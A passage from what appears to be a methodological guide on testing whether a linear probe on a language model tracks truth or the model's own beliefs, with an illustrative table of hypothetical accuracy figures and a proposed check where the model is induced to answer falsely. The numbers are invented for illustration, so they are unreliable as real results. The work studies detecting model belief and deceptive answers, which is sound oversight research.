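6. **Rival explanations.** Include items where the answer or popular belief differs from the model's belief, and compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text.
7. **A refitted probe's scores** beside those of the frozen one.

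Suppose a probe trained on simple geography statements is 93% accurate on held-out ones. The tester applies it to 1,000 medical statements and also refits it on a separate set of medical facts that the model knows.

| Medical statements (illustrative) | Number | Frozen, truth | Frozen, belief | Refitted, truth | Refitted, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and belief agree | 700 | 92% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
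| False, but the model accepts it | 100 | 26% | 74% | 24% | 76% |
| True, but the model rejects it | 100 | 34% | 66% | 32% | 68% |
| All with a belief label | 900 | 78.2% | 87.1% | 79.3% | 89.1% |
| No belief | 100 | 52% | | 51% | |
| All statements | 1,000 | 75.6% | | 76.5% | |

The probe is 92% accurate on the medical facts that the model knows, and refitting adds only two points, so the direction has hardly changed. With truth labels alone, readers would see only a fall in accuracy from 93% to 75.6%, and most would say that the probe had failed to generalize. Of its 244 errors by those labels, 140 are on statements the model is mistaken about and 48 are on statements it has no belief about. On the disagreement set, the probe matches the model's belief 70% of the time (95% Wilson interval 63% to 76%).

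The table doesn't yet show whether the probe tracks the model's belief or its answer, because the model normally says what it believes. Suppose the tester also gets the model to answer falsely about 200 medical facts it knows, and the probe matches the model's belief on 170 of them. Suppose the probe also scores myths that the model rejects no higher than obscure falsehoods. The tester could then claim that the probe detects this model's beliefs in medicine as well as geography, though less reliably where the model is mistaken. A hospital that used the probe to catch false medical claims would still get a warning about only 26 of the 100 false claims that the model accepts.
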